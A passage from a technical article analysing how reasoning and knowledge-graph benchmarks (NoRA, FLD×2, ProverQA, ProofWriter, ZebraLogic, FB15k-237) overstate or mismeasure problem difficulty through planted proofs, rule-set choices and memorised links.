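The gap between 51% and 81% is too large to be sampling error. With 390 problems, the margin of error on the lower figure is about 5 points, or somewhat more if several queries come from the same story. Das and colleagues devised the definition after seeing the surprising scores, but it isn't circular, because it sorts problems by their logic and not by whether the network got them right.

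Even so, sorting the problems shows where a network fails, but not how it reaches its correct answers. A more direct test would change the story and check whether the prediction changes. Suppose an edit removed the facts that make Shah underage and moved his home out of U. The story would no longer determine where Rob lives, but Rob would still be Daisy's brother. A network that had been excluding Shah should stop predicting that Rob lives in U, while one that had been ignoring him would still predict it.

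Hard problems may also differ from the rest in ways unrelated to exclusion. Their derivations pass through the extra node of an ambiguous fact, which lengthens the route through the graph and involves special edge labels. The 81% score does not isolate this effect, because it combines queries like Rob and Daisy, which never touch the ambiguous fact, with queries like Sean and Daisy, which pass through it without excluding anything. If a separate score for the second kind were also low, the difficulty would lie in reading ambiguous facts and not in ruling options out.

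Another possibility is that the training set contained few hard ambiguous problems. Das and colleagues balanced it by depth, width, backtrack load and off-path edges, and none of these counts distinguishes such problems from the others. If the set did contain few of them, the 51% would reflect the training data and would be only weak evidence of what an edge transformer can learn.

A solver that picked Sean or Shah at random and then reasoned correctly would get Rob's home right at least half the time, so 51% does not mean that the network excludes impossible options half the time.

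NoRA's construction makes this kind of gamble safer for some queries. Every query has an answer that holds in all consistent refinements, and between a person and a place that answer can only be "living in" or "not living in", never both. Whichever one holds in one consistent refinement must therefore be the answer. In the earlier story about Ryan, a solver that relied on this could stop once it had found that Ryan lives in KGP if Brutus's colleague is Phil, without considering the case where the colleague is Sheila. It would skip the contradictions and also a consistent case that the width formula counts. Das and colleagues' definition of hardness does not identify problems that allow this shortcut.

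Skipping contradictions explains the backtrack results less well. Das and colleagues knew that models often skip contradictions, so for the ambiguous backtrack test they made sure that the high load occurred in a consistent refinement. They took the same precaution for the depth and off-path tests, but describe none for Test-W. A network that ignores contradictions should therefore still need a roundabout proof in the backtrack test, so skipping them cannot by itself explain a score of 78.5%. One possible explanation is that a query's load is the largest value over its consistent refinements, and another refinement may offer a more direct proof. A network that used the easier refinement would often be right. The difference in training sets is at least as plausible an explanation, and the sorted Test-W results are not evidence for or against it.

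The most useful missing test of width would compare hard problems above and below the training limit of 5. If accuracy on hard problems were also about 51% at low width, the need to exclude an option would explain the failures, and the number of derivations would not help explain them. If accuracy on hard problems fell as width rose, width would be measuring a real source of difficulty that doesn't show up in the easy problems in Test-W. The reported scores are compatible with either outcome.

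Das and colleagues conclude that some ambiguities are more challenging than others and that width "only partially captures" these differences. They write that a high width makes a problem difficult only for a solver that follows the ideal reasoning process. Later work on the benchmark has not taken the question further. Their revised version, NoRA v1.1, contains no ambiguous problems. *Project Auto-World*, which builds on that version, analyses depth, backtrack load and off-path edges but not width, and lists reasoning with disjunctive rules as outside its scope.

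## A stated proof length is not the length a problem requires

Reasoning width includes derivations that a solver may not need to answer the query. The number of steps in a proof, a much more common label, can mislead in a similar way because a generator often takes it from a single proof that it built itself. Juran and colleagues call this *planting* a proof. Their audit of eight reasoning datasets, published in November 2026, compares the proofs that generators plant with what a solver has to do.

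### How a generator plants a proof

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, describe how they generate FLD×2, a set of logic problems for training language models. The generator picks an inference rule at random and draws it as a small tree, with its conclusion at the root and its premises as leaves. It then adds another rule at the root that can take this conclusion as a premise, and repeats this step until the tree has the required depth. It can also extend the tree at the leaves. The finished tree is the planted proof, which has between one and eight steps. Its leaves become the facts of the problem, and its root becomes the hypothesis to prove or disprove. Finally, the generator adds up to 20 distractors, which are statements that the planted proof does not use.

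*Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProverQA, whose problems are generated backward from the goal. The generator chooses a rule that could support the goal, uses an automatic prover to work out which of the rule's other statements must be true or false, and then treats each of those statements as a new goal. It stops at the desired number of steps. Problems with one or two steps are labelled "easy", three to five "medium", and six to nine "hard".

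Software can check every step of a problem's stated proof. This shows that a solver can reach the answer in that many steps, but not that it needs that many. A shorter proof may exist because two facts combine in a way the problem generator did not plan, one rule replaces two, or a distractor provides another route.

A valid proof can be far longer than necessary. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a theorem prover whose raw proofs typically run to many thousands of lines because they include every inference from the dead ends of its search. A second program removes these dead ends. Planted proofs are much tidier, but each may be only one of many possible proofs.

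### Measuring what every proof has in common

The measures in the audit are easiest to see in a small story from Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*:

- Charlie is blue.
- Charlie is big.
- Blue people are kind.
- Kind people are young.
- Big, young people are quiet.

To show that Charlie, who is blue, is quiet, a solver must infer that he is kind, then that he is young, and then that he is quiet. If a generator had started with this three-step proof and then added the distractor "Blue people are young", the label would still be 3, but a solver could skip the step about kindness and finish in two steps.

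Juran and colleagues use five measures to describe such differences:

- The *smallest proof* is the one with the fewest rule applications. It has three steps in the original story and two with the distractor. NoRA's reasoning depth is the same count when a story has no ambiguous facts.
- The *shallowest proof* is the one with the fewest levels. Suppose the original story said that Charlie is tall and that tall people are big, instead of saying that he is big. The smallest proof would then have four steps but still only three levels, because the step to "big" sits beside the chain from "blue" to "young".
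- The *number of minimal proofs* counts the proofs from which no step can be dropped. With the distractor there are two, one with two steps and one with three. The longer proof still counts, because it fails if any of its own steps is missing.
- A *mandatory step* is a rule application that occurs in every proof. All three steps are mandatory in the original story. With the distractor, only the last one is, from "big and young" to "quiet".
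- The *forced share* is the number of mandatory steps divided by the size of the smallest proof. It is 3/3 = 100% in the original story and 1/2 = 50% with the distractor.

Listing every proof in order to find the mandatory steps would often be impractical. Tafjord and colleagues report that some of their deepest questions have more than 3,000 proofs. Juran and colleagues use a removal test instead:

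1. Find any one proof of the answer.
2. Forbid one of its steps, and derive everything that still follows from the facts and rules.
3. If the answer no longer follows, the step is mandatory.
4. Repeat this for each of the other steps in the proof.

A mandatory step occurs in every proof, so a solver only needs to test the steps in the proof it has already found. In the story with the distractor, a solver that starts from the three-step proof runs three tests, forbidding one step each time. If it forbids the step to "kind" or the step from "kind" to "young", the direct route remains. If it forbids the last step, nothing else leads to "quiet", so only the last step is mandatory.

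### Problems with no mandatory step

The removal test can make a long problem look trivial. The earlier problem with two separate ten-step proofs has a forced share of zero, although its smallest proof has ten steps. The number of mandatory steps counts only the particular inferences a solver cannot avoid, and the minimum total it has to make is the length of the smallest proof.

Juran and colleagues sort problems without a mandatory step into four kinds. In the first, the answer is already among the facts. In the second, the answer takes one step, but more than one rule application can supply it. Problems of the other two kinds take at least two steps and are either re-routed (several proofs from the same premises) or over-determined (several sufficient sets of premises).

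If we add a rule that a sister's grandmother is also one's own, the earlier story about Nadia, the mother of Omar, allows two proofs that Nadia is Quentin's grandmother. A solver can first work out that Omar is Quentin's father and then that Nadia is Quentin's grandmother. It can also first work out that Nadia is Petra's grandmother and then apply the new rule to Petra's sibling Quentin. Both proofs use all three facts and take two steps, but they share no steps.

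The number of such proofs grows quickly. Juran and colleagues give an example with the premises *a*, *a* → *b*, *b* → *c*, *c* → *d*, *d* → *e* and *e* → *f*, where the arrow means "if … then" and the goal is *f*. The planted proof works through the letters in five steps. If the rule set also allows a solver to merge two neighbouring implications, such as *a* → *b* and *b* → *c* into *a* → *c*, it can combine the six premises in any grouping. The number of groupings for *n* steps is a Catalan number:

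C(n) = (2n)! / (n! (n + 1)!)

For *n* = 5 this gives 42 minimal proofs. Each has five steps and uses every premise, but no step occurs in all of them. Without the merging rule, all five planted steps would be required.

A solver can ignore some of the relevant facts in an over-determined problem, such as the one about Emma and the vault, but not in a re-routed one. Unlike re-routing, over-determination doesn't depend on the rule set, as long as the rules can derive everything that follows from the facts.

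### Labels that hold up

Juran and colleagues translated each dataset into a form that their software could analyse and checked the translations against the original labels. For example, they re-derived the answers to all 11,376 of ProofWriter's true-or-false questions.

They applied the same idea to plans in Blocksworld, part of the planning benchmark *PlanBench* (2022). A solver rearranges stacks of blocks with a hand that holds one block at a time, and each action counts as a step. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the goal is to put blue on red. One of the shortest plans has four actions: lift red off blue, put red on the table, pick up blue, and stack it on red. The solver could instead put red on yellow, so only the other three actions occur in every plan.

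The table gives averages for four of the audited samples. In Blocksworld, the smallest proof is the shortest plan.

| Sample | Label | Smallest proof | Mandatory steps | Forced share | Problems with no mandatory step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 5 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 94% | 0.7% |
| Blocksworld plans | none | 7.6 | 6.3 | 84% | 0% |
| FLD×2, depth 5 | 5 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 68% | 18% |
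| ZebraLogic, single cells | none | at most 3.48 | 0.84 | at least 22% | 71% |

In ProofWriter and Blocksworld, the stated length is a good measure of the length a problem requires. On average, 84% of the actions in a shortest Blocksworld plan are unavoidable, and 53% of the problems have only one shortest plan.

ProofWriter's labels are reliable partly because its generator derives everything that follows from a problem's facts and rules before picking the questions, rather than building the problem around a chosen proof. The generator builds on a method that Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) introduced in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*. It starts with a random set of up to 16 facts and nine rules, and labels each provable statement with the depth of its shallowest proof, so the label accounts for any shorter route.

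This method guarantees the depth but not the mandatory steps, since a statement could have several equally shallow proofs. The audit shows that such statements are rare in ProofWriter. It also shows that 85% to 90% of the facts are never used and that the mandatory steps of the depth-5 questions involve only 42 combinations of rule types, so a dataset with accurate labels can still test a narrow range of reasoning.

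### Labels that overstate the work

An FLD×2 problem with a label of 5 has only about two mandatory steps. The difference of about three steps has several sources:

- About 0.65 of a step is a matter of bookkeeping. FLD×2 counts the move from a general statement to a particular case as a step, and the audit does not. Without these moves, the average planted length is 4.35.
- Another 1.27 steps disappear because of shortcuts. About half of the problems have a proof shorter than the planted one, which brings the average smallest proof down to 3.08 steps.
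- The last step is one that a solver has to make in some form but can replace with a different one. This leaves 2.08 mandatory steps.

The pattern changes with the label:

| FLD×2 label | Planted length without bookkeeping | Smallest proof | Mandatory steps | Minimal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 1.93 | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
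| 4 | 3.29 | 3.17 | 1.71 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 4.35 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 3.56 |

For labels up to 4, the smallest proof is almost as long as the planted one, so the labels are roughly accurate for proof length. They are much less informative about which inferences a solver has to make. From label 2 upwards, only about half of the planted steps are mandatory. The gap between planted and mandatory steps grows from almost nothing at label 1 to 2.3 steps at label 5.

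The figures are least complete for the deepest problems. Juran and colleagues left out 35% of the depth-5 problems because their rule set could not derive them. The omitted problems involve assumptions made for the sake of argument or statements that something exists, and they could need more steps than the rest. The counts also depend on the rule set, although the result was similar under FLD×2's own rules.

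Planting sometimes works better than this. Juran and colleagues used the same general method as FLD×2 to plant proofs in their own version of propositional logic, and the forced share was 87%. The method can produce problems whose steps are mostly mandatory, but it does not guarantee this.

In ProverQA, the audit looked at premises instead of steps, so the result does not depend on a choice of inference rules. Each problem comes with a chain of reasoning that cites certain premises. These always suffice, but often a smaller set does too:

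| ProverQA tier | Planted steps | Problems where a smaller set of premises suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–2 | 8% |
| Medium | 3–5 | 30% |
| Hard | 6–9 | 54% |

The label is therefore least reliable where the problems are meant to be hardest. One would expect this if each planted step had some risk of being unnecessary. With an independent risk of 10% per step, about 34% of four-step problems and 55% of problems with seven or eight steps would contain at least one unnecessary step, close to the figures for the medium and hard tiers. The same calculation gives about 15% for the easy tier, which is too high, so the risk may rise somewhat with length. Either way, a generator that works well for short proofs can produce many flawed labels when its users increase the depth.

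Exaggerated proof lengths can still rank problems correctly by difficulty. When Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o reason step by step, it got 94% of the easy problems right, 79% of the medium ones and 50% of the hard ones. The hard problems were clearly harder for this model, even though more than half of them need fewer premises than their solutions cite. But the tiers differ in more than length, since hard problems also require more varied inferences, such as concluding that a condition is false because its consequence is false.

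### Whole puzzles and single answers

Solving a whole problem can require all of its clues even when finding each individual answer requires few of them. The program that generates *ZebraLogic* puzzles starts with a full set of clues and removes them one at a time until removing any other would allow a second solution. Juran and colleagues confirmed that filling in the whole grid requires every remaining clue, but 71% of the single cells they analysed have no mandatory step.

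One of the benchmark's example puzzles has three houses in a row and six clues. Three of the clues are enough to place Eric:

- Eric is the person who likes milk.
- The person who loves cooking lives directly to the left of the person who likes milk.
- The person who likes milk does not live in house 2.

Eric must live in house 3, and a solver can find this out in several ways:

- The milk drinker cannot live in house 1, because the cook lives to the left, and does not live in house 2. That leaves house 3, and the milk drinker is Eric.
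- The cook cannot live in house 3, because the milk drinker lives to the right. Nor can the cook live in house 1, because the milk drinker would then be in house 2. So the cook lives in house 2, and Eric, the milk drinker, lives next door in house 3.
- The milk drinker cannot live in house 1 or 2, so neither can Eric. That leaves house 3 for him.

No inference occurs in all three arguments, but each uses all three clues. The cell is re-routed rather than over-determined. This is typical, since only 6% of the cells in the audit have a second minimal set of clues. About another third of the cells have no mandatory step because the answer is already given or takes a single step.

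The result matters mainly for scoring the puzzles. A model can fill in Eric's house correctly without using the other three clues, so its accuracy on individual cells is weak evidence that it can handle all the constraints together. ZebraLogic's main score counts only completely correct grids, which avoids most of this problem.

In LogicGraph, Wu and colleagues take the opposite approach and give every conclusion several proofs. They assign each new premise its own symbol so that no extra proofs arise by accident. Juran and colleagues searched for proofs missing from the benchmark and found none in the two lower tiers, or in the quarter of the top tier where their search finished. LogicGraph's count of proofs therefore appears accurate.

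### Counting changes to a box

Similar problems arise when a label counts events instead of inferences. The Boxes data (Kim and Schuster, 2023) describe the contents of seven boxes and then a series of operations that add, remove or move objects. A model has to say what a box contains at the end. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Box 1 starts with a peach. Someone puts a watch into Box 1, removes a jar from Box 2 and moves an apple from Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 ends up with a peach, a watch and an apple.

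Researchers usually group the results by the number of operations that affect the box in question. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) explains that this separates real tracking from trivial cases, where nothing happens to the box and a model can copy its contents from the opening description.

Juran and colleagues tested which operations matter by replacing each one with "nothing happens" and checking whether the answer changed. If someone puts a book into a box and later takes it out, two operations affect the box, but only the removal matters to the final answer. Without the first operation, the book still wouldn't be in the box. For 94% of boxes with five or more operations, the answer depended on fewer operations than the label stated. As in ProverQA, the label is often too high for the supposedly hardest problems.

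A solver does not have to follow even the relevant operations in order. In the standard version of the data, the last sentence that names an object always determines where it is, so a solver can look up the last mention of the apple, the watch and the peach separately, however long the story is.

Tang and colleagues found that language models also do without step-by-step tracking. They trained simple classifiers on the internal state of CodeLlama-13B just before it answered. For objects that the story mentioned, the classifiers identified whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, but identified which of the seven boxes it was in less than 30% of the time. The model seems to gather the relevant information once the question names a box. It does not necessarily use the last-mention rule, and they found that it handles removals with a fragile mechanism that suppresses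 the removed object everywhere. They suspect that naming each object in the operations reduces the need for models to track changes.

A small change in wording makes the last-mention rule much less reliable. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) gives the example "Move the contents of Box H to Box F", which a solver can follow only if it knows what was in Box H. Kim and Schuster's harder version uses such moves. On that version, Juran and colleagues found that the rule gives the right answer in 82% of cases after one operation and 54% after five or more.

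## Counts change with the rules a solver may use

In Juran and colleagues' audit, the chain from *a* to *f* has one proof if the only rule allowed is *modus ponens*, which lets a solver infer *y* from *x* and *x* → *y*, and so work through the letters in turn. Also allowing *hypothetical syllogism*, which lets a solver merge the neighbouring implications *x* → *y* and *y* → *z* into *x* → *z*, raises the count to 42.

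### Where the 42 proofs come from

We can write the six premises in a row as *a*, *a* → *b*, *b* → *c*, *c* → *d*, *d* → *e*, *e* → *f*. Each rule replaces two neighbours with a single item, so reaching *f* takes five steps. The proofs differ only in how they bracket the six items.

Here are two of them:

| Step | Working from the left | Working from the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* and *a* → *b* give *b* | *d* → *e* and *e* → *f* give *d* → *f* |
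| 2 | *b* and *b* → *c* give *c* | *c* → *d* and *d* → *f* give *c* → *f* |
| 3 | *c* and *c* → *d* give *d* | *b* → *c* and *c* → *f* give *b* → *f* |
| 4 | *d* and *d* → *e* give *e* | *a* → *b* and *b* → *f* give *a* → *f* |
| 5 | *e* and *e* → *f* give *f* | *a* and *a* → *f* give *f* |

The two proofs have no step in common. Even the last steps differ, because one reaches *f* from *e* and the other reaches it from *a*. These two proofs alone show that the problem has no mandatory step.

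To count all the proofs, we can sort them by their last step, which always infers *f* from some letter *x* and the implication *x* → *f*. If *x* is *c*, the first three premises have merged into *c* and the last three into *c* → *f*. Three items can merge in two ways, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 such proofs. The same reasoning gives 14 proofs that end from *a*, 5 from *b*, 5 from *d* and 14 from *e*:

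14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14 = 42

The steps of the original proof are uncommon among the 42 proofs. Its first and last steps each occur in 14, and the three in between each occur in only four or five.

The new rule also allows a shallower proof. A solver can derive *b*, *b* → *d* and *d* → *f* separately, then combine the first two into *d*, and finally reach *f*. This still takes five steps, but they form three levels instead of five.

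### What an added rule can change

Juran and colleagues prove that added rules can move these measures in only one direction. Take a rule set C and a larger one, C′, that contains all of C's rules and some others. All the rules must be sound, meaning that they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and both sets must work with the same stock of formulas. For any goal that C can prove:

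- Every step that is mandatory under C′ is also mandatory under C.
- The smallest proof under C′ has at most as many steps as the smallest under C.
- The shallowest proof under C′ has at most as many levels as the shallowest under C.
- Every minimal proof under C is still minimal under C′, so the number of minimal proofs cannot fall.

Every proof under C is also a proof under C′, so the new rules can only add proofs. If a proof under C avoids a step, that proof still avoids it under C′. The shortest proof under C′ cannot be longer than the shortest under C. A proof that is minimal under C stays minimal under C′ because removing one of its steps leaves only applications of the old rules, and those did not reach the goal under C.

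Adding rules can overturn a finding that a step is required, but not a finding that it isn't. One proof that avoids the step is enough to show that a solver doesn't need it, and that proof remains valid whatever rules are added. A step is required only if every possible proof uses it, and a new rule may allow a proof that doesn't.

The audit's figure of about two mandatory steps in FLD×2's depth-5 problems is therefore an upper limit for a solver that has the audit's rules plus others. When Juran and colleagues added *contraposition*, which turns *x* → *y* into "if not *y*, then not *x*", the average fell from 2.08 mandatory steps to 1.37. With contraposition available, no application of *modus tollens* is ever mandatory. Modus tollens infers "not *x*" from *x* → *y* and "not *y*", and a solver can now get the same result by contraposing the implication and applying modus ponens.

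The finding that 94% of the smallest proof is mandatory in ProofWriter applies to a solver that uses the rules on one individual at a time. It does not carry over to a solver that can also combine rules. In the earlier story about Charlie, such a solver could combine "blue people are kind" and "kind people are young" into "blue people are young", and would then never have to infer that Charlie is kind.

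The guarantee also doesn't cover the forced share, because that is a ratio. Suppose every proof of a goal ends with the same step, and a solver can reach that step by either of two separate two-step routes. The smallest proof then has three steps, one of them mandatory, so the forced share is 33%. If a new rule shortens one route to a single step, the smallest proof has two steps, one still mandatory, and the forced share rises to 50%.

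### How far the counts can move

Juran and colleagues tested how much the rules matter by adding new ones that each combine two existing rules. The average number of mandatory steps fell by about a fifth, from 11.1 to 8.7. The order of the problems changed less. The rank correlation between the old and new counts, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.83 for mandatory steps and 0.98 for the depth of the shallowest proof. The correlation was lower, at 0.66, for how the mandatory steps feed into one another.

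This is reassuring for test makers who only want to rank their problems, but it covers only one kind of change. Other rules can shorten some problems drastically and barely affect others. Under modus ponens alone, the chain from *a* to *f* has five mandatory steps and Charlie's story has three. Adding hypothetical syllogism reverses the order, leaving the chain with none and the story with one. The story keeps a mandatory step because its last rule requires Charlie to be both big and young, and hypothetical syllogism cannot merge a rule with two conditions into a simple chain.

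Logicians have long treated proof length as dependent on both the theorem and the proof system. In *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, Cook and Reckhow (1979) compared systems by how the length of the shortest proof grows with the length of the formula. They showed that proofs can be translated between ordinary textbook systems, which they call Frege systems, with at most a constant factor more lines, provided the systems use the same connectives. The translation replaces each application of a rule in one system with a fixed derivation in the other. Although a constant factor matters little for growth rates, it makes a large difference in a benchmark whose labels run from 1 to 12.

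Other systems have no such limit. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle: *n* pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only *n* − 1 holes. For each *n*, a logical formula expresses this. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, studied proofs of these formulas in resolution, a system with one main rule: from "A or *x*" and "B or not *x*", infer "A or B". He proved that no polynomial in the length of the formula bounds the length of the shortest proof, and Krajíček (2019) notes in *The Cook-Reckhow definition* that Haken's lower bound is exponential.

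Haken adds that the proofs become polynomial in length if resolution gains one more rule, which lets a proof introduce a new symbol as an abbreviation for a formula. Cook and Reckhow had used this rule in a Frege system to write out the usual argument by induction:

1. Assume that *n* pigeons occupy *n* − 1 holes, one pigeon to a hole.
2. Take away the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, move it to the one that the last pigeon has left.
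3. Now *n* − 1 pigeons occupy *n* − 2 holes, still one to a hole.
4. Repeat until two pigeons have to fit into one hole, which is a contradiction.

Each round describes the new arrangement in terms of the previous one. These descriptions triple in length every round unless the proof uses abbreviations, which keep its total length to about *n*⁵. Krajíček points out that a later proof by Buss, which formalises counting instead, has polynomial length in Frege systems even without abbreviations. The theorem therefore needs extremely long proofs in resolution but has fairly short ones in systems that can express a better argument.

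### Rules that models bring with them

A benchmark's labels give the number of steps under the benchmark's own rules, but a learned reasoner may use other rules. Das and colleagues kept NoRA's world rules free of redundancy, which makes the derivations longer, so it took six steps to show that Mona, the sister of Tim's daughter Lisa, is also his daughter. The world rules imply a more direct rule that if X is the father of Y, and Z is the sister of Y, then Z is the daughter of X. A network that learned this rule from examples would need one step instead of six, and the problem's backtrack load would fall from 2 to 1/3, but the network would have to memorise more rules.

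Architecture matters too. An edge transformer updates its information about two people through a third, so it can merge any two neighbouring stretches of a path, much as hypothetical syllogism does. If it knows the relations that arise along the way, it can cover two facts after one round of updates, four after two and eight after three. In principle, four rounds are enough for a chain of ten facts, which takes nine rule applications, but training may not produce this strategy.

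The monotonicity result is of little use for such a network, because the network may have learned some implied rules while failing to learn some of the world rules. Its rule set would then lack some of the benchmark's rules, and the label could be too high or too low. OpenAI's o3 is closer to the case that the result covers, because Das and colleagues put all the world rules in its prompt and it could also use rules it had learned in training. As long as o3 can apply the rules it is given, NoRA's depth is an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof available to it.

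A model may also have learned a theorem that makes most of the work unnecessary. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* gives the example of colouring the nodes of a graph with two colours so that no two neighbours match. This is possible exactly when the graph has no cycle of odd length. A model that applies this theorem can answer "no" as soon as it finds a triangle, without trying any colours. The paper describes such sound shortcuts as invaluable in practice but a problem for tests of reasoning ability, so its own tasks use abstract symbols. These prevent a model from using knowledge about graphs or families, but it can still use general rules such as hypothetical syllogism.

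### o3 and the sibling rule

The clearest suspected case in NoRA concerns the everyday rule that a sibling of my sibling is my sibling. (It needs an exception for myself, and it can fail for half-siblings.) NoRA's world rules don't include it, and a solver that follows them has to go through a parent. Suppose that Ana is Ben's sibling, Ben is Cleo's sibling, and Paul is Ben's parent. The derivation takes four steps:

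1. Paul is Cleo's parent, because he is the parent of her sibling Ben.
2. Ben is Paul's child, because Paul is his parent.
3. Ana is Paul's child, because her sibling Ben is.
4. Ana is Cleo's sibling, because Paul is a parent of both.

According to Das and colleagues, this always takes at least four steps under the world rules, and o3 appeared to do it in one. Each use of the direct rule would save at least three steps. A problem of depth 10 would take o3 at most seven steps if the pattern occurred once, and at most four if it occurred twice in separate parts of the proof.

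The direct rule shortens the derivation and also doesn't use the fact about Paul. That fact is an off-path edge, because Paul is not on the path from Ana through Ben to Cleo. For a solver with the direct rule, this part of the problem therefore has no off-path edge.

Das and colleagues inferred the shortcut from the problems that o3 solved. On problems with many off-path edges, o3's accuracy was, to their surprise, slightly better at the greatest depths than at moderate ones. They examined its successes and found that every problem it had solved above depth 9 contained the sibling pattern.

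They also asked o3 to list the world rules it had used. It tended to name relevant rules but omit many others that the derivation required, especially when there was a lot of off-path reasoning. o3 may have skipped steps, or it may have reported its reasoning carelessly. The lists also could not show directly whether o3 had used the sibling rule, because it had to identify world rules by number and the sibling rule has no number.

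The pattern among the solved problems is suggestive, but how strong this evidence is depends on how common the pattern is among the problems that o3 failed. It may be very common, since it adds several steps and so helps to push a problem above depth 9. Suppose, for illustration, that o3 solved five such problems. If 90% of all problems at that depth contained the pattern, there would be a 59% chance that all five did, even if the pattern made no difference to o3. If only 30% contained it, the chance would be about 0.2%. Das and colleagues do not give the actual share.

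Comparing o3's accuracy on problems with and without the pattern, at the same depth and with the same number of off-path edges, would settle that point. The comparison wouldn't show that o3 uses the direct rule, since problems with the pattern could be easier for another reason.

A sharper test would remove Paul from the story. The world rules would then not imply that Ana is Cleo's sibling, but a solver with the direct rule would still conclude that she is. NoRA contains no such queries, because its generator only produces questions about relations that follow from the world rules.

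Another test would add the direct rule to the rule set and recompute the depth of every problem. If o3 uses the rule, its accuracy should follow the new depths more closely than the old ones, and the problems above depth 9 that it unexpectedly solved should be shallower under the new count. Das and colleagues adjusted some of the world rules in NoRA v1.1 to deal with this kind of shortcut.

Researchers could also replace the family words with invented ones, as Pashby did with "wug" for siblings, and define them only through the world rules. o3 would then be less likely to use the everyday rule, so its accuracy should fall more on problems with the sibling pattern than on other problems of the same depth.

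## Counted steps already settled by memory or by a single event

If o3 skips steps in NoRA, it probably uses a rule that the benchmark lacks. A learned reasoner can also skip steps without an extra rule, either because it remembers facts it was supposed to work out or because a single event in the story settles several parts of the question at once. Researchers have measured the first effect mostly in questions about knowledge graphs, and the second in questions about what people believe about one another's beliefs.

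### Grading a query by its shape

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as a link from *Spider-Man 2* to Blu-ray for the film's release format. These graphs have large gaps. Freebase, for example, includes more than 3 million people but gives a nationality for only 25% of them and parents for only 6% (Abbasi and Heindorf, 2025, *CQD-SHAP*).

*Complex query answering* is the task of finding entities that meet several conditions when some of the relevant links are missing. The model has to predict which missing links are likely to exist, whereas in NoRA the answer follows from the given facts by fixed rules. To build a test, researchers hide some of a graph's links at random and train the model on the rest. In FB15k-237, a benchmark drawn from Freebase, 20,438 of the 310,079 links (6.6%) are hidden for testing.

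These benchmarks grade a query by its shape:

- *One link*: Which team does Aaron Judge play for?
- *Two-link path*: Where is the team that Aaron Judge plays for?
- *Two-way intersection*: Which films have New York City as a location and are available on Blu-ray?

Larger queries extend or combine these shapes, and a query with more links is supposed to be harder.

The model answers by ranking all the entities in the graph. A correct answer earns 1 if it comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/10 if tenth, ignoring any other correct answers ranked above it. The score is the average of these values, multiplied by 100 in the figures below.

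### From three links to one

Take the question "Which actor performed in a film shot in New York City and distributed on Blu-ray?" Every answer rests on three links: one from a film to New York City, one from the same film to Blu-ray, and one from the actor to the film. Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?*, show that the answers in FB15k-237 still differ in how many links a model has to predict, because the training graph already contains some of them:

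| Answer | Links to predict | Equivalent query |
|---|---|---|
| K. Dunst | 1 | One link |
| J. Bryant, K. Chandler | 2 | Two-link path or two-way intersection |
| A. Serkis | 3 | None simpler |

The question amounts to a two-way intersection if a model has to predict both the film's location and its format, or to a two-link path if it has to predict one of these and the actor's part in the film.

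When several films connect the same actor to New York City and Blu-ray, Gregucci and colleagues count the missing links on the route with the fewest. The benchmarks leave out answers with no missing links, since a look-up would find them.

The links in the training graph cost a model little. Some methods store the graph and look them up, and a neural network may have memorised them, since it trained on them. The audit found that for some query shapes, up to 98% of the answers need only one predicted link. The table gives the results for FB15k-237, along with the scores of QTO, a method that looks up known links and predicts the others:

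| Query shape | Answers with one missing link | Answers with all links missing | QTO, all answers | QTO, one missing | QTO, all missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link path | 98.1% | 1.9% | 16.6 | 16.7 | 4.0 |
| Three-link path | 97.2% | 0.1% | 15.6 | 15.8 | 5.0 |
| Two-way intersection | 96.0% | 4.0% | 39.7 | 40.8 | 5.7 |
| Three-way intersection | 91.6% | 0.2% | 54.6 | 56.4 | 5.4 |

QTO's overall score is always within two points of its score on answers with one missing link. The overall score of 54.6 for three-way intersections hides a much lower score, about a tenth of that, when the method has to predict all three links.

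Hiding links at random makes this skew almost inevitable. Suppose each link is missing with probability *p*, independently of the others. Both links of a two-link path are then missing with probability *p*², and at least one is missing with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². Because the benchmark keeps only answers with at least one missing link, the share of answers that need both is

p² / (1 − (1 − p)²) = p / (2 − p)

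With *p* = 0.066, this is 3.4%, so about 97% of the answers need only one predicted link. For three-link paths, the same calculation gives 93% with one missing link and 0.15% with all three missing. The actual shares with one missing link are slightly higher, as expected, because the audit picks the route with the fewest missing links. Gregucci and colleagues note that these benchmarks use a split taken from tests of single-link prediction, where it did not cause this problem.

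The number of missing links is also an incomplete measure of difficulty. With one link missing, QTO scores 15.8 on three-link paths and 56.4 on three-way intersections, compared with 46.7 on plain one-link queries. In an intersection, the known links narrow the candidates. On a path, a known link may lead to many entities, and the model has to select the relevant one. Gregucci and colleagues found that another method, CQD, scored lower as the number of such entities grew.

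Queries with "or" seemed to be an exception, because they were harder than their shape implied. A model needs only one link to answer "Which films came out in France or in Japan?", so it should be about as easy as a one-link query. Yet GNN-QE, a graph neural network, scored 42.8 on one-link queries and 16.2 on two-way "or" queries. Gregucci and colleagues traced the gap to faulty test answers whose routes included links that did not exist even in the full graph. Without those answers, the "or" score was 40.7.

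### A solver that stores the training graph

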